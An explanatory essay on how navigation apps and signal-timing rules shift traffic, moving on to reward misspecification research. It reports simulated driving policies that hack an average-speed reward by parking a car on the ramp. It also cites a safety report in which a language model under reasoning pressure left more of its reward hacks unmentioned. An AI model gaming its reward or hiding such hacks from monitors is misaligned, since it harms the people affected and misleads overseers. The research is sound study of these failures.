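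*Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (Keimer, Laurent-Brouty et al., 2017) illustrates this with a model of Pasadena, near Los Angeles. Each hour, 27,500 vehicles travel along the I-210 freeway or one of two parallel arterials (main streets with traffic lights). With no app users, roughly the situation in 2005, most drivers stay on the freeway even though the arterials are faster. As app use grows, more drivers leave the freeway and the travel times converge. The times become equal when about 17 per cent of drivers use an app, because a small share of the freeway's traffic is enough to fill the arterials.

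Convergence alone does not show that anybody is worse off. In the ten-unit example, if drivers without an app always took the motorway, two units of app users on the local road would be enough to cut the trip from 20 minutes to 18 for every driver, with or without the app.

The result can change if the local road already has traffic. Suppose three units of local drivers use it for trips the motorway doesn't serve, and it takes them 15 minutes. Each extra unit of traffic adds four minutes. App users leave the motorway until one unit has switched and both roads take 19 minutes. The ten units that started on the motorway save one minute each, a total of 10, but the three local units lose four minutes each, a total of 12. Total travel time therefore rises, even though every recommendation was correct for the driver who received it.

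Residents along the new routes also suffer other harms that the app does not score. In *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation*, Kuncheria, Walker and Macfarlane (2021) propose 23 indicators for judging routing strategies, including traffic on residential streets, traffic near schools in the morning, and delay in disadvantaged communities. They point out that a strategy designed to save fuel may send more vehicles through neighbourhoods, so replacing travel time with fuel in the score would not protect residents. The framework's five themes do not include road maintenance, although a city that receives more through traffic also has to pay for the extra wear on its streets.

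Navigation apps have benefits. Cornacchia and colleagues cite a Google simulation of Salt Lake City in which the company's routing reduced average travel time by 6.5 per cent and carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7 per cent. Google stands to gain from a favourable result, and conditions could have worsened on some streets even though the citywide average improved.

### Florence, Milan and Rome

To compare cities and apps, Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom, and fed them into a traffic simulator. They estimated trips in the three cities from vehicles' GPS records. In each simulation they randomly assigned a share of vehicles to follow one app, from none to all in steps of 10 per cent. The other vehicles took the simulator's fastest route, with random errors to represent imperfect knowledge. The researchers ran each case ten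 times, in light traffic and in traffic close to congestion.

As adoption of navigation apps continued to rise past a threshold of 25 to 50 per cent, drivers used fewer and fewer roads. At full adoption, the number of road segments that at least one vehicle used was 12 to 14 per cent lower in Florence, 4 to 7 per cent lower in Milan and 10 to 14 per cent lower in Rome than with no app users. The effect on emissions depended on how busy the roads were.

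| City | Emissions in light traffic, full adoption | Emissions in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 2 to 5% lower | Lowest at 70–80% adoption, then rising |
| Milan | 7 to 11% lower | 19 to 22% lower at full adoption with Google Maps and TomTom; lowest at 60–70% adoption with Mapbox and Bing Maps |
| Rome | Between 4% lower and 2% higher | Lowest at 20–70% adoption, depending on the app; up to 9% higher at high adoption |

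In heavy traffic, the first app users probably help by moving to roads that other drivers overlook. When most drivers have the app, they fill those roads. Results were worst in Rome, where the apps sent traffic to major roads that were already busy, while in Florence they sent it to an arterial with spare capacity. TomTom's fuel-saving option followed much the same pattern as the others, so an environmental score for each trip did not produce the best result for the city.

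These simulations seem to contradict the Pasadena model, because the apps moved traffic towards large roads. In Milan, the share of emissions on highways and major arterials rose from 10 per cent with no adoption to 26 per cent with full adoption. Part of the difference arises because this figure groups the two road types together, so it doesn't show drivers leaving a freeway for an arterial. The Pasadena model also assumes that most drivers without an app stay on the freeway, whereas the Italian simulations assume that they already look for fast routes and make small mistakes. Whether apps add traffic to side streets therefore depends on what drivers would otherwise have done, which neither study measured.

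The results for full adoption may also be too pessimistic. The researchers requested routes for future dates, so the apps based them on typical traffic and could not react to congestion in the simulation. A live app would have diverted some drivers from the crowded roads.

### Live information and Braess's paradox

Live information can still lead drivers to a worse outcome. The classic example is Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everybody's trip longer. In Boyles and colleagues' version, six vehicles choose between two mirror-image routes, each with a narrow link and a wide link. The narrow link takes 10 minutes times the number of vehicles on it, and the wide link takes 50 minutes plus one minute per vehicle. With three vehicles on each route, a trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

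The city then opens a short link that lets drivers use both narrow links and avoid both wide ones. The new link takes 10 minutes plus one minute for each vehicle on it. The first driver to try it finishes in 81 minutes, saving two, but slows the vehicles already on the second narrow link. Drivers keep switching until two vehicles are on each of the three routes and every trip takes 92 minutes. Nobody returns to an old route because that trip would take 93. An app that recommended the new link would correctly identify each driver's best choice but help make all six worse off.

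An app that reacts quickly can also make traffic unstable. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, model drivers who can change course at every junction. In their model, congestion can swing back and forth indefinitely between two parallel highways as drivers leave whichever road has become slower. They propose limiting how fast drivers react, for example by updating the recommendations less often. This makes each recommendation slightly more out of date but stabilizes the traffic.

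*Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) models an app that compares travel times only beyond a fork, so a queue on the approach doesn't change its advice. Suppose 3,000 vehicles an hour arrive at a fork where each road can carry 2,000. One road is quicker even when full, and 80 per cent of the traffic, 2,400 vehicles an hour, heads for it. The queue on the approach grows by 400 vehicles an hour, although the slower road could take another 1,400. The risk of such a queue is greatest when many drivers have the app and nearly all of them follow its advice.

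### A signal that keeps following the traffic

Traffic engineers ran into the same problem decades before navigation apps. Smith (1979), in *Traffic control and route-choice; a simple example*, found that Webster's method, a standard procedure for timing signals, could severely reduce the number of vehicles a network can carry once drivers choose their own routes.

In Boyles and colleagues' adaptation of Smith's example, two roads of equal length meet at a signal. The narrow road can pass 30 vehicles a minute during green, and the wide road can pass 60. A trip on either takes one minute plus the delay at the signal, and 35 vehicles a minute choose between them. In each one-minute cycle, the narrow road has 48 seconds of green and the wide road has 12. At user equilibrium, 23.6 vehicles a minute take the narrow road and every trip takes 2.11 minutes.

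The narrow road is then at 98 per cent of its capacity and the wide road at 95 per cent. A traditional rule, also part of Webster's method, sets the green times so that these percentages are equal. An engineer who follows it gives the narrow road another 0.3 seconds of green. Some drivers then switch to the narrow road, which pushes its percentage above the wide road's again, and the engineer repeats the adjustment.

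| Adjustments made | Green for the narrow road (seconds) | Vehicles a minute on the narrow road | Vehicles a minute the junction can pass | Minutes per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 23.6 | 36.0 | 2.11 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 23.8 | 35.9 | 2.26 |
| 5 | 49.1 | 24.3 | 35.5 | 3.12 |
| 10 | 49.5 | 24.7 | 35.3 | 5.11 |
| 20 | 49.88 | 24.91 | 35.1 | 16.58 |

A second of green lets one vehicle through on the wide road but only half a vehicle on the narrow one, so each adjustment reduces the junction's capacity. As capacity falls towards the arrival rate of 35 vehicles a minute, the delay grows without limit.

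The rule is partly at fault, because equal percentages are only a proxy for low delay. By the textbook's delay formula, the first adjustment would lengthen the average trip to 2.20 minutes even if nobody changed route. But a controller that minimized delay itself for the observed flows would move about 0.1 seconds of green to the narrow road. This would shorten the average trip to 2.09 minutes if drivers kept their routes, but once they had responded, the trip would take about 2.15 minutes, longer than before the change.

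Dickson's *A note on traffic assignment and signal timings* (1981) used a small example to show that an intuitive method from earlier articles could increase total travel time, the quantity to be minimized. The Dutch thesis *Integrated Anticipatory Control of Road Networks* describes a 1977 experiment in which Allsop and Charlesworth alternated between retiming signals and recalculating drivers' routes. Two different starting patterns of traffic led to two different final timings, so the process could not be relied on to find the best one.

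Even a symmetrical network can become unpredictable. In *A splitting rate model of traffic re-routeing and traffic control*, Smith and Mounce (2011) studied two identical roads with a signal that quickly equalizes the percentages. In light traffic, an even split between the roads is stable against small disturbances. Above a certain level of traffic, a slight excess on one road gives it more green time, which attracts more drivers, until nearly everyone is on that road. If the signal can pass 30 vehicles per minute and each additional vehicle per minute on a road adds 0.03 minutes to the drive, the tipping point under their formula is 28 vehicles per minute. The shift to one road does not always lengthen trips, but an engineer cannot predict which road drivers will end up on.

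### Smith's alternative policy

Smith's alternative, P0, multiplies the delay on each approach by the number of vehicles that approach can pass per minute of green. The controller then shifts green time towards the approach with the larger product. This favours roads with more capacity, even if few drivers use them yet, whereas the traditional rule favours roads that are already busy.

In the two-road example, drivers' choices keep the delays equal, so the wide road's product is always twice the narrow road's. The controller therefore keeps giving the wide road more green until every driver uses it. By the textbook's delay formula, the wide road ends up with about 44 seconds of green, and the trip takes 1.1 minutes, roughly half the original time.

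Smith, Liu and Mounce (2015), in *Traffic control and route choice; capacity maximization and stability*, prove a more general result for networks with constant demand. If drivers switch only to quicker routes and signals follow P0, delays stay bounded whenever the network has enough capacity for the demand. The proof assumes that the delay at each signal follows a known formula. Extending it to demand that varies over the day remains a challenge.

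They also show that newer policies lack this property. Max-pressure control, an idea from radio networks, gives green to the approaches with the greatest pressure, which depends on their queues and how fast they can discharge. It can keep queues stable if drivers' routes are fixed. In the counterexample, 2.5 vehicles arrive each second. The main street can pass two vehicles a second during green, and three bypasses that share the signal's other phase can pass one a second each. The main street must get at least three sevenths of the green.

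The main street is the quickest route when empty, so drivers take a bypass only when the main street's queue is long enough to cancel that advantage. A version of max-pressure control responds to the long queue by giving the main street more green time, and eventually all of it. The main street alone can pass only two vehicles a second, fewer than arrive, so its queue grows without limit. Under the P0 control policy, each phase gets half the green time and the queues stop growing.

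P0 protects capacity but does not minimize delay. Suppose the three bypasses, when empty, take one, two and three minutes longer than an empty main street. Under P0, every trip takes six minutes longer than it would on an empty main street. Fixed signals that gave the bypasses 55 per cent of the green would reduce the extra time to three minutes. But an engineer would need to know the demand to choose that setting, whereas P0 requires only the delays at the signal and each approach's discharge rate.

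### Timing signals for the traffic they will cause

A controller can do better if it predicts how drivers will respond. Taale and van Zuylen (2003) describe such a method, anticipatory control, in *The effects of anticipatory traffic control for several small networks*. In simplified notation, the controller chooses the green times g that minimize

Σ f*(g) · c(g)

where the sum runs over all routes, f*(g) is the number of drivers who will use a route at user equilibrium under those green times, and c(g) is the time the route will then take. A reactive controller instead keeps the flows at their observed values while it chooses g. In Smith's two-road example, the anticipatory solution is to leave the signal green for the wide road permanently, which reduces the trip to 1.01 minutes.

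In game theory terms, the road manager leads a Stackelberg game, moving first and anticipating how drivers will respond. The best green times are hard to find because many combinations are better than any slightly different one without being the best overall. Taale and van Zuylen therefore search with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best timings found so far. To save computing time, they predict drivers' reactions only one day ahead instead of calculating the full equilibrium for every candidate.

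An optimizer that anticipates drivers' responses must model them as well as the current flow, and its results depend on the quality of that model. *Integrated Anticipatory Control of Road Networks* considers only changes of route, although drivers may also travel at another time or switch from public transport to a car. It also notes that Dutch motorways and urban roads usually have different managers, each responsible only for its own part of the network. Anticipation does not correct this scope misspecification, because a manager could predict drivers' responses perfectly and still ignore the delay those responses cause on another manager's roads.

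Research on steering drivers through recommendations is at an early stage. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) presents an algorithm that guides simulated users as they learn which routes to take, but warns that its model does not apply directly to people. It would take a field experiment to find out whether drivers keep following an app that sometimes gives them a slower route.

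The response may also change if software chooses the route. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), AI agents repeatedly chose between two roads. When an advisory containing a warning replaced plain numerical reports, no agent took the recommended road in the next round, and the average trip took 100 minutes. The average was 91 to 96 minutes in later rounds, compared with about 70 to 74 for groups that had numerical reports throughout. People given the same warning took the less crowded road, so a traffic authority that had tested the advisory only on people would have mispredicted the agents' response.

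## A simulated car that stops on the ramp to raise average speed

A signal controller running Webster's method or P0 applies a rule that an engineer wrote. In reinforcement learning, a program instead works out its own rule, called a policy, by trial and error. It takes actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts the policy to earn more reward.

A program is trained to maximize a score, called its reward. If designers cannot measure what they care about, or find it hard to optimize, they have to reward a proxy. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies to control simulated cars joining a highway and rewarded them for high average speed. The more capable policies raised the average by keeping a car stopped on the entrance ramp permanently. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in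 a way that defeats the score's purpose.

### The merging experiment

Most of the simulated vehicles followed a standard formula for human driving, in which drivers go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The policy controlled the remaining cars by setting their acceleration. It received the position and speed of only the cars it controlled and the cars immediately ahead of and behind them.

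The intended goal was short commutes without hard acceleration. In the paper's main example, the proxy replaced commute time with the average speed of all vehicles. Pan and colleagues trained policies on the proxy and then scored them on the intended goal, which they call the true reward. Each policy was a neural network, and the researchers varied the number of adjustable parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

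The smaller policies merged, which slowed the highway traffic a little. The larger ones stopped their cars before the merge and kept them there. The highway cars greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to make room for them, so average speed rose. Average commute time also rose, because the stopped cars never arrived.

This did not require an advanced AI system. The researchers' example of acceptable behaviour on this task was a policy with a single hidden layer of four units, and even networks thousands of times larger would be tiny compared with a modern language model.

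### Why the average favours a stopped car

Suppose there are 21 cars, one of them on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 average 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 25 metres per second and the stopped car counts as zero, so the average is 500/21, or 23.8, and the score improves by 19 per cent.

Suppose each car has one kilometre to go. With merging, every trip takes 50 seconds, a total of 1,050. With the ramp car stopped, the other 20 trips take 40 seconds each, a total of 800. Once the stopped car has waited 250 seconds, the group has lost time overall, and it loses another second for every further second the car waits. The average speed doesn't reflect this loss, because a stopped car counts as zero however long it stands there, even though its commute keeps getting longer.

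Stopping the car pays whenever the speed the others gain, added together, exceeds the speed it gives up. With 20 cars on the highway and a merging speed of 20 metres per second, it pays if merging would slow each of the others by more than 1 metre per second. With 100 cars, 0.2 metres per second would be enough. The drivers on the ramp therefore fare worst where they are most outnumbered. (The old Twin Cities meters also ignored waiting time on the ramps, but they did eventually let everybody through.)

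### Weighting, ontology and scope

Pan and colleagues distinguish three ways a proxy can be wrong. One is misweighting, where the proxy contains everything the designers care about but in the wrong proportions. If the goal is to cut both commute time and the carbon emissions from accelerating, a reward that penalizes acceleration too lightly will produce too much of it.

An ontological misspecification measures the same concept with a different quantity. Long commutes and low speeds are both reasonable definitions of congestion and usually occur together, but stopping a car on the ramp raises average speed while lengthening that car's commute. The score includes the stopped car's speed as a zero but omits a variable, the time its passengers lose.

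The motorway agency in the ten-unit example makes the error called scope misspecification. Pan and colleagues illustrate it with a city that monitors speeds only on highways, because monitoring every road is too expensive, and so pushes congestion onto local streets. In their simulated version, the reward covers only speeds near the merge. If the stopped car in the illustration waited outside the monitored stretch, the score would be 25 instead of 23.8, and stopping the car would raise the score even if merging barely slowed the others.

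A proxy can have more than one of these faults. A city that switched from measuring highway speeds to measuring highway travel times would fix the ontological fault but still ignore local streets.

### Four traffic proxies and five others

The researchers built four faulty proxies for the traffic simulator. Besides the merge, they used a bottleneck where the road narrows from four lanes to two and then to one.

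| Traffic proxy | Type of fault | Did true reward fall as policies grew? | Was there a sudden transition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalizes acceleration too little | Weighting | No | No |
| Penalizes lane changes too little | Weighting | Yes | Yes |
| Uses average speed instead of commute time | Ontology | Yes | Yes |
| Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |

The other five proxies were for pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, suddenly in four of them, so wrong proxies were often harmless. In the Atari game, rewarding a pilot for surviving while firing as little as possible also raised the ordinary game score, because planes that survived longer passed more checkpoints.

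The count of five depends partly on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the insulin task, the true reward was the cost of treatment and the proxy was the patient's health risk. Larger policies lowered the risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive, so the case counts as a failure even though many patients would call it a success. This objection applies less to the traffic cases, because no driver wants to wait on a ramp indefinitely.

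### Sudden transitions

In the ten-unit example, the damage grew smoothly as the agency diverted more traffic. In the merging task, the proxy reward jumped and the true reward collapsed once policies reached a certain size. This may be because a car that merges slowly probably holds up the highway more than one that merges briskly, so a policy gains nothing by slowing down unless it stops completely.

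A designer who tested only smaller policies would have had little warning. The proxy reward is not a reliable warning either. In another traffic test, Pan and colleagues kept the network the same size but let it choose accelerations more precisely. The true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant.

They also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward, by comparing an unknown policy's actions with those of a trusted one. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. On the average-speed task, a detector that used the average difference between the policies' actions scored 55 per cent, and one that used the spread between the largest and smallest differences scored 71 per cent. On the scope task, the first detector scored 75 per cent and the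 second 57 per cent. These tests involved only 23 and 16 policies, so the reversal may be chance, but a designer would not have known which detector to trust.

### A good proxy until somebody optimizes it

Pan and colleagues checked whether these proxies were simply bad ones by calculating the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 simulated runs, once for policies that had barely begun training and once for the version with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was mostly strong and positive, and training reduced it only somewhat. A designer who saw such a correlation could easily have accepted the proxy.

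Only the merging task with average speed had a negative correlation. The paper's best-known example is therefore poor evidence for its claim that reward hacking occurs even with well-correlated proxies. The evidence for that claim comes from the other tasks.

Average speed looks like a much better proxy for commute time when people are driving. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used the same traffic simulator with a model of human driving controlling the cars, and found that higher average speeds went with shorter commutes. The two findings are compatible because the correlation depends on which situations arise. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so data on their behaviour includes almost no cases where average speed rises while commutes get longer.

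The same thing can happen with a proxy that is too narrow. Highways and local streets usually both slow down at rush hour because more people are travelling, so highway speed is a fair guide to delay everywhere. It stops being a fair guide when an agency raises it by keeping drivers off the highway.

Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of reward hacking on this point. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They call a proxy reasonable if its correlation r with the true reward is positive in the situations the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition excludes proxies that were never related to the goal and results that are merely mediocre.

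### Limiting the departure from ordinary driving

If a proxy fails in unfamiliar situations, one remedy is to penalize a policy for entering them. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for this approach. Let P be the gain in proxy reward over the base policy and G the gain in true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then:

G ≥ [ P − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ] / r

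The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy's situations and actions differ from the base policy's. Each combination of situation and action has a ratio, which is the share of time the new policy spends there divided by the share the base policy spends there. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's time, minus one. It is zero if the two policies behave identically.

With a correlation of 0.8, a χ² of 0.5 and a proxy gain of 0.6, the true gain is at least 0.22. But if a car stands on the ramp 0.1 per cent of the time under human driving and half the time under the new policy, χ² is about 249, counting only whether the car is standing there. The proxy would then have to rise by about 9.5 standard deviations for the theorem to guarantee any true gain. Training therefore maximizes the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ².

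Chatbot developers already use a related penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, to keep a model close to an earlier version of itself. The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio, so it rises slowly for very unusual behaviour. If human drivers stopped on the ramp only 0.01 per cent of the time, χ² in the example would rise tenfold, to about 2,500, but the KL divergence would rise only from 2.8 to 3.9.

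Chatbot developers also usually compare the two models' choices of action. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for comparing the resulting situations instead, because small differences in action can accumulate. Suppose a human driver waiting on a ramp has a 10 per cent chance of setting off in any given second, and so waits 10 seconds on average. A policy with a 1 per cent chance waits 100 seconds on average, and one with a 0.1 per cent chance waits 1,000. The two policies' actions are almost the same, since they stay put in a given second with probabilities of 99 and 99.9 per cent, but the second keeps its passengers waiting ten times as long. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

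Situations are harder to compare than actions, because nobody can calculate in advance how often a policy will reach each situation. The researchers train a second network to distinguish the situations the new policy reaches from those the base policy reaches. The more confidently it can do so, the larger the penalty. They alternate between retraining this network and retraining the policy.

### The traffic results

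The next table gives the median true reward over five training runs in the traffic simulator. Values closer to zero are better, and all the penalties use χ².

| Training method | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| None (the base policy, a model of human driving) | −2.28 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 |
| Proxy with a penalty on unusual actions | −1.29 |
| Proxy with a penalty on unusual situations | −2.18 |
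| Proxy with a penalty on unusual combinations of the two | −1.15 |
| True reward | −0.93 |

Training on the proxy alone produced a result 25 times worse than human driving. The penalty on combinations of situation and action prevented this and achieved 84 per cent of the improvement possible with training on the true reward.

However, the traffic task gives little support to the argument about situations and actions. The penalty on actions achieved 73 per cent of the possible improvement, and the penalty on situations alone only 7 per cent. The guarantee for situations alone requires a reward that doesn't depend on the action, and the original traffic task also penalizes acceleration, which may explain the poor result. The argument fares better on the insulin and pandemic tasks, where penalties on actions brought no improvement over the base policy and the other penalties did. (In their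 insulin task, Laidlaw and colleagues treat health as the true reward and cost as the proxy, the reverse of the choice that Pan and colleagues made.)

The published figures also come from the penalty strength that worked best, which the researchers identified using the true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward would not need a proxy. The theorem gives a recommended strength, but that value depends on r, which the designer would have to estimate from situations where both rewards are known.

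To set a second-best toll, an authority must know how much delay each driver causes on the untolled road. With this method, a designer needs only to recognize when conditions on the ramp are unlike those under human drivers, without estimating the harm they cause. But the designer must still observe the ramp. If the second network had data only from the highway, a policy could fill the ramp with stopped cars and the penalty might hardly change. The method also penalizes only departures from the base policy, so it leaves in place any harm that policy already does.

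*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) extends this idea by training a policy against the worst true reward consistent with the proxy and the assumed correlation. If the base policy never visits a situation, the correlation puts no limit on how low the true reward there could be, so training pushes the policy to avoid it. In situations the base policy does visit, the exact worst case is somewhat better than the earlier bound. In the example with a proxy gain of 0.6, the guaranteed true gain is 0.26 instead of 0.22.

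In five test environments, their policies did better in the worst case than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, which is unsurprising because they were optimized for the worst case. Their average rewards were also higher, and varied less, over a wide range of correlations, which is more informative.

### Writing a better reward

Designers can also try to add the missing quantity to the reward. *Z-Merge* (2025) describes a controller for merging cars whose reward includes a "deadlock penalty", which grows as a car nears the end of the acceleration lane, to keep cars from getting stuck there. Another term penalizes actions that lengthen queues on the highway before the merge or in the acceleration lane. These terms address the stopped car directly, but a designer has to foresee the failure and choose each term's weight. The queue term still leaves out vehicles waiting farther back on the ramp.

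*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) uses language models to help people specify what they want. Two models, one acting as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, discuss a task and agree on a few measurable features. The program then generates pairs of imagined outcomes, has a judge pick the better one in each pair, and fits weights to the choices. This produces a reward function without running the simulator, which is useful where trial and error would be slow or dangerous.

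To test the method, the researchers compared how the new reward and a known "ground-truth" reward ranked simulated runs from the environments that Pan and colleagues had used. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. In the tests below, a language model acted as the judge, using a written description of the goal. The alternative was to have a language model write the reward directly from the same description.

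| Traffic goal | Description | Imagined outcomes | Written directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | Realistic | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Speed, safe distances and gentle acceleration | Realistic | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| Speed, safe distances and gentle acceleration | Very detailed | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Both methods easily reproduced the reward that had led the car to stop in 2022 but largely failed to reproduce the fuller reward. The new method did much better than the direct method on insulin dosing, scoring 0.85 to the direct method's 0.27 when given a realistic description of a health-based goal.

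Neither traffic goal includes commute time, so even a perfect score would not rule out a stopped car. The fuller goal makes stopping less attractive because it squares each car's shortfall from a target speed, adds the squares and takes the square root. With a target of 25 metres per second and the 21 cars from the earlier illustration, the result is 22.9 if the car merges and 25 if it stops. Lower is better, so merging scores slightly better. With 25 or more cars on the highway at the same speeds, stopping would again score better.

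Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train policies on the rewards they produced, partly because of the compute required. They argue that comparing rankings tests a reward on all the runs, not just on the best one a policy happens to find. But reward hacking depends on the outcomes that a policy trained on a faulty reward would reach. The test runs may include few of these, because they came from policies being trained on the ground-truth reward.

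Large language models can show a similar displacement, from what they write to what they leave out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. During the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

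## A formal model of objectives that leave something out

Only five of the nine faulty proxies that Pan and colleagues tested lowered the true reward, so an incomplete objective does not always do harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use a small mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* to work out when it must do harm. They write about an AI system and its designer, but the mathematics applies equally to a road agency.

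### Attributes, resources and a partial score

The model describes the world by L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. Utility, U, rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C ≤ 0, where the function C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lower bound, which is the worst value it can take.

The designer's proxy depends on only J of the L attributes and increases with each of them. The optimizer changes the world, passing only through feasible states, and eventually brings the proxy as close as possible to its highest feasible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the optimizer behaves.

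Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they score the site only on revenue and engagement. Let utility be the sum of the four attributes, and let their squares add up to at most 100, so that each extra unit of an attribute uses more resources than the last. In this version every attribute has a lower bound of zero, and the site starts at (3, 3, 5, 5). The table shows one route the optimizer could take.

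| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Resources used | Score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 5, 5 | 68 | 6 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 6, 6, 3.74, 3.74 | 100 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 100 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 100 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimizer spends unused resources, without reducing any attribute, until it reaches the best feasible state, (5, 5, 5, 5). From there it can raise the score only by taking resources from diversity and well-being. At (7, 7, 1, 1) utility is back to its starting value. The last step removes what remains of both omitted attributes and adds only 0.14 to the score.

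### Why omitted attributes fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem says that if the optimization settles at some final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there.

To prove it, suppose the optimizer has settled at a state where community well-being, say, is still above its minimum. Lowering well-being slightly would free some resources, because C rises with every attribute. The optimizer could spend them on revenue, which would raise the score because the proxy ignores the loss of well-being. A state with a higher score was therefore available, which contradicts the assumption that the optimizer gets as close as possible to the highest score.

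The final state can be better than the starting point. If the site had started at (3, 3, 3, 3), the same optimizer would have raised utility from 12 to 14.1.

### When the loss has no limit

The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The condition is that, for every utility level u, however low, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a utility of at least u is compact when the lower bounds are ignored. A compact set includes its own boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. This means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u.

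Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when optimizing any incomplete proxy can push utility arbitrarily low. For any u and any omitted attribute, there is a threshold such that optimization eventually pushes utility down to u or lower if the attribute's lower bound is below the threshold. Compactness guarantees that, among the states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy score. The optimizer can raise that score further by lowering the omitted attribute, provided the lower bound leaves room, so the states with the highest scores all have utility below u.

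*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, illustrates the role of the lower bound with an example. Utility is x + y, the resource constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy covers only x. If y cannot fall below 0, the optimizer stops at x = 4.25 and y = 0. If y could fall to −100, the optimizer would lower it by that full 100 to raise x to 4.32, a gain of 0.07 in score.

Without compactness, a trade-off can remain worthwhile forever. In Neth's example, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y, and the proxy covers only y. Moving one unit of resources from x to y raises utility by one, so optimizing the proxy does no harm however far it goes.

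Most trade-offs get worse as they continue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this with an attribute's sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In the website example, the sensitivity of each attribute is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 1/6 for the scored attributes and 1/10 for the omitted ones, so resources do more good on the scored attributes. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal. At (7, 7, 1, 1) the sensitivity is 1/14 for the scored attributes and 1/2 for the omitted ones, so each unit of resources the optimizer moves from omitted to scored attributes does seven times as much harm as good.

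The website example doesn't quite fit the second theorem, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use it to illustrate. The square of an attribute rises with the attribute only above zero. Below zero, lowering an attribute further uses more resources, so the optimizer would gain nothing by doing it. In the example, omitted attributes fall to a minimum and utility falls below its starting level, but the loss is limited.

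### Three remedies and what they assume

One remedy is to forbid the optimizer to change the omitted attributes. The designer sets the proxy equal to utility with those attributes at their current values, so every gain in score is a gain in utility. From (3, 3, 5, 5) this leads to the best state, but only because diversity and well-being happened to start at their best values. From (3, 3, 1, 1) it leads to (7, 7, 1, 1), which improves utility but leaves it four below the maximum. The remedy also requires the optimizer to protect attributes that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult, and researchers have tried to approximate it with impact measures.

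Another remedy is to let the designer inspect the world at regular intervals and then change the proxy or switch the optimizer off. Without further assumptions this guarantees nothing, because the optimizer might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in score before the first inspection. The only safe choice in that case is to switch it off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the optimizer is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when that lets it raise a scored one. If the designer always scores the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, and the world changes slowly enough between inspections, each step raises utility. On the website, the designer would begin by scoring revenue and engagement. If the optimizer overshot to (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74), the designer would score diversity and well-being instead.

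This procedure can stall even when a better state exists. At (4, 4, 4, 7.21), where utility is 19.2, three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity. The proxy can include only two of them, so the optimizer might take resources from the third, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Combining the two remedies solves that problem. The designer scores the most and least sensitive attributes, and the optimizer holds the others fixed. Starting from (4, 4, 4, 7.21), the first round evens out the first and last attributes, giving (5.83, 4, 4, 5.83). The second round gives (5, 5, 4, 5.83), and the third gives (5, 5, 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best state if returns diminish and costs rise in the usual way.

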